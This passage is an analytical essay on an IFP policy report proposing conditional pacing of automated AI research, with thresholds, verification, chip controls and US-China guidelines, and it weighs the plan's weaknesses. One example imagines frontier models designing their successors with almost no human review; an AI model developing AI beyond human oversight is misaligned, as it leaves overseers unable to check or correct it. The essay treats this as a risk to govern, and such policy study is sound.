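In August 2026 IFP published the most detailed attempt to combine the two positions. It first examined the claims in the employees' letter and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research. The length of software tasks that models can complete has been doubling roughly every seven months, and a simple forecast by the evaluator METR is that AI will do over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. There was less evidence that this was speeding up AI progress overall. Anthropic's tests suggested a faster trend, while Epoch AI saw no recent change. IFP thought the case for serious risk rested more on qualitative arguments but was strong enough to justify preparing.

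IFP chose its recommendations by five criteria. A policy should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse

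The 23 recommendations that follow fall into seven areas.

| Area | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | A law on incident reports that covers models used only inside a company |
| Government capacity | 3 | CAISI staff working inside frontier companies |
| Risk strategy | 1 | Guidelines with thresholds for automated research |
| Verification | 6 | A data centre whose work outsiders can fully verify |
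| Resilience | 2 | $80 million a year to detect new pathogens early |
| A longer US lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chipmaking machines |
| International cooperation | 2 | Joint guidelines with China |

IFP's version of pacing is conditional. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power from that research to serving customers, building applications, making models safer or strengthening society's defences. For example, a company whose models had begun to design their successors with almost no human review might move half the chips used for that work to finding flaws in hospital software. AI would keep spreading through the economy while the riskiest part of its development slowed down.

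Under the plan, a longer lead would allow more time for safety work and give American diplomats more leverage in talks with China. Meanwhile, engineers would develop verification tools, and officials would use the new dialogue to draft guidelines with China and discuss which tools each side might accept. As a modest precedent, IFP cites the safety commitments that both American and Chinese companies signed at the 2024 Seoul summit.

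Whether the lead would be long enough depends on how long the safety work takes. IFP says that in the best case policy could extend the current eight-month lead to more than two years. According to an industry estimate, stopping distillation would add about seven months, though the companies behind such estimates have an interest in a high figure. Tighter controls could also raise the American advantage in computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold, which IFP expects to add "several months". If the second factor of ten adds as much time as the first, the total lead would be 8 + 7 + 8 = 23 months, so two years is possible but optimistic.

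In his September essay, quoted by Gould and Bostock, Amodei suggests that an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The current lead would not cover that, but the best-case lead might. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any plausible lead. For people who agree with him, the talks with China are the essential part of IFP's plan, but only two of its 23 recommendations are about international cooperation.

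IFP does reconcile the two sides on what to do first. Supporters of racing can back tighter chip controls, better intelligence on Chinese AI and more electricity for data centres, while supporters of restraint can back incident reporting, verification and joint guidelines. Each side would probably accept most of the other's list, since few of the measures slow American companies down today.

But the plan mostly postpones the harder choice. IFP leaves CAISI to set the thresholds, and doesn't ask the government or the companies to commit to the guidelines that would include them. Crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources, so someone would still have to decide whether to slow down while a rival kept going. The fourth criterion makes this especially difficult, because a company that was alone in moving its chips away from research would put itself at the disadvantage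 IFP wants to avoid. The plan therefore works best if every competitor accepts the same limit.

Postponing a decision is sensible when preparing for it takes few resources and more evidence is coming, but the preparations have to be finished before the decision is due. Tighter chip controls would extend the American lead only gradually, and methods for verifying a slowdown have barely moved beyond early research. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that fully automated AI research could arrive by 2028. If they are right, American officials may have to decide whether to slow down when the American lead is not much longer than it is today and there is no tested way to check whether China has slowed down.
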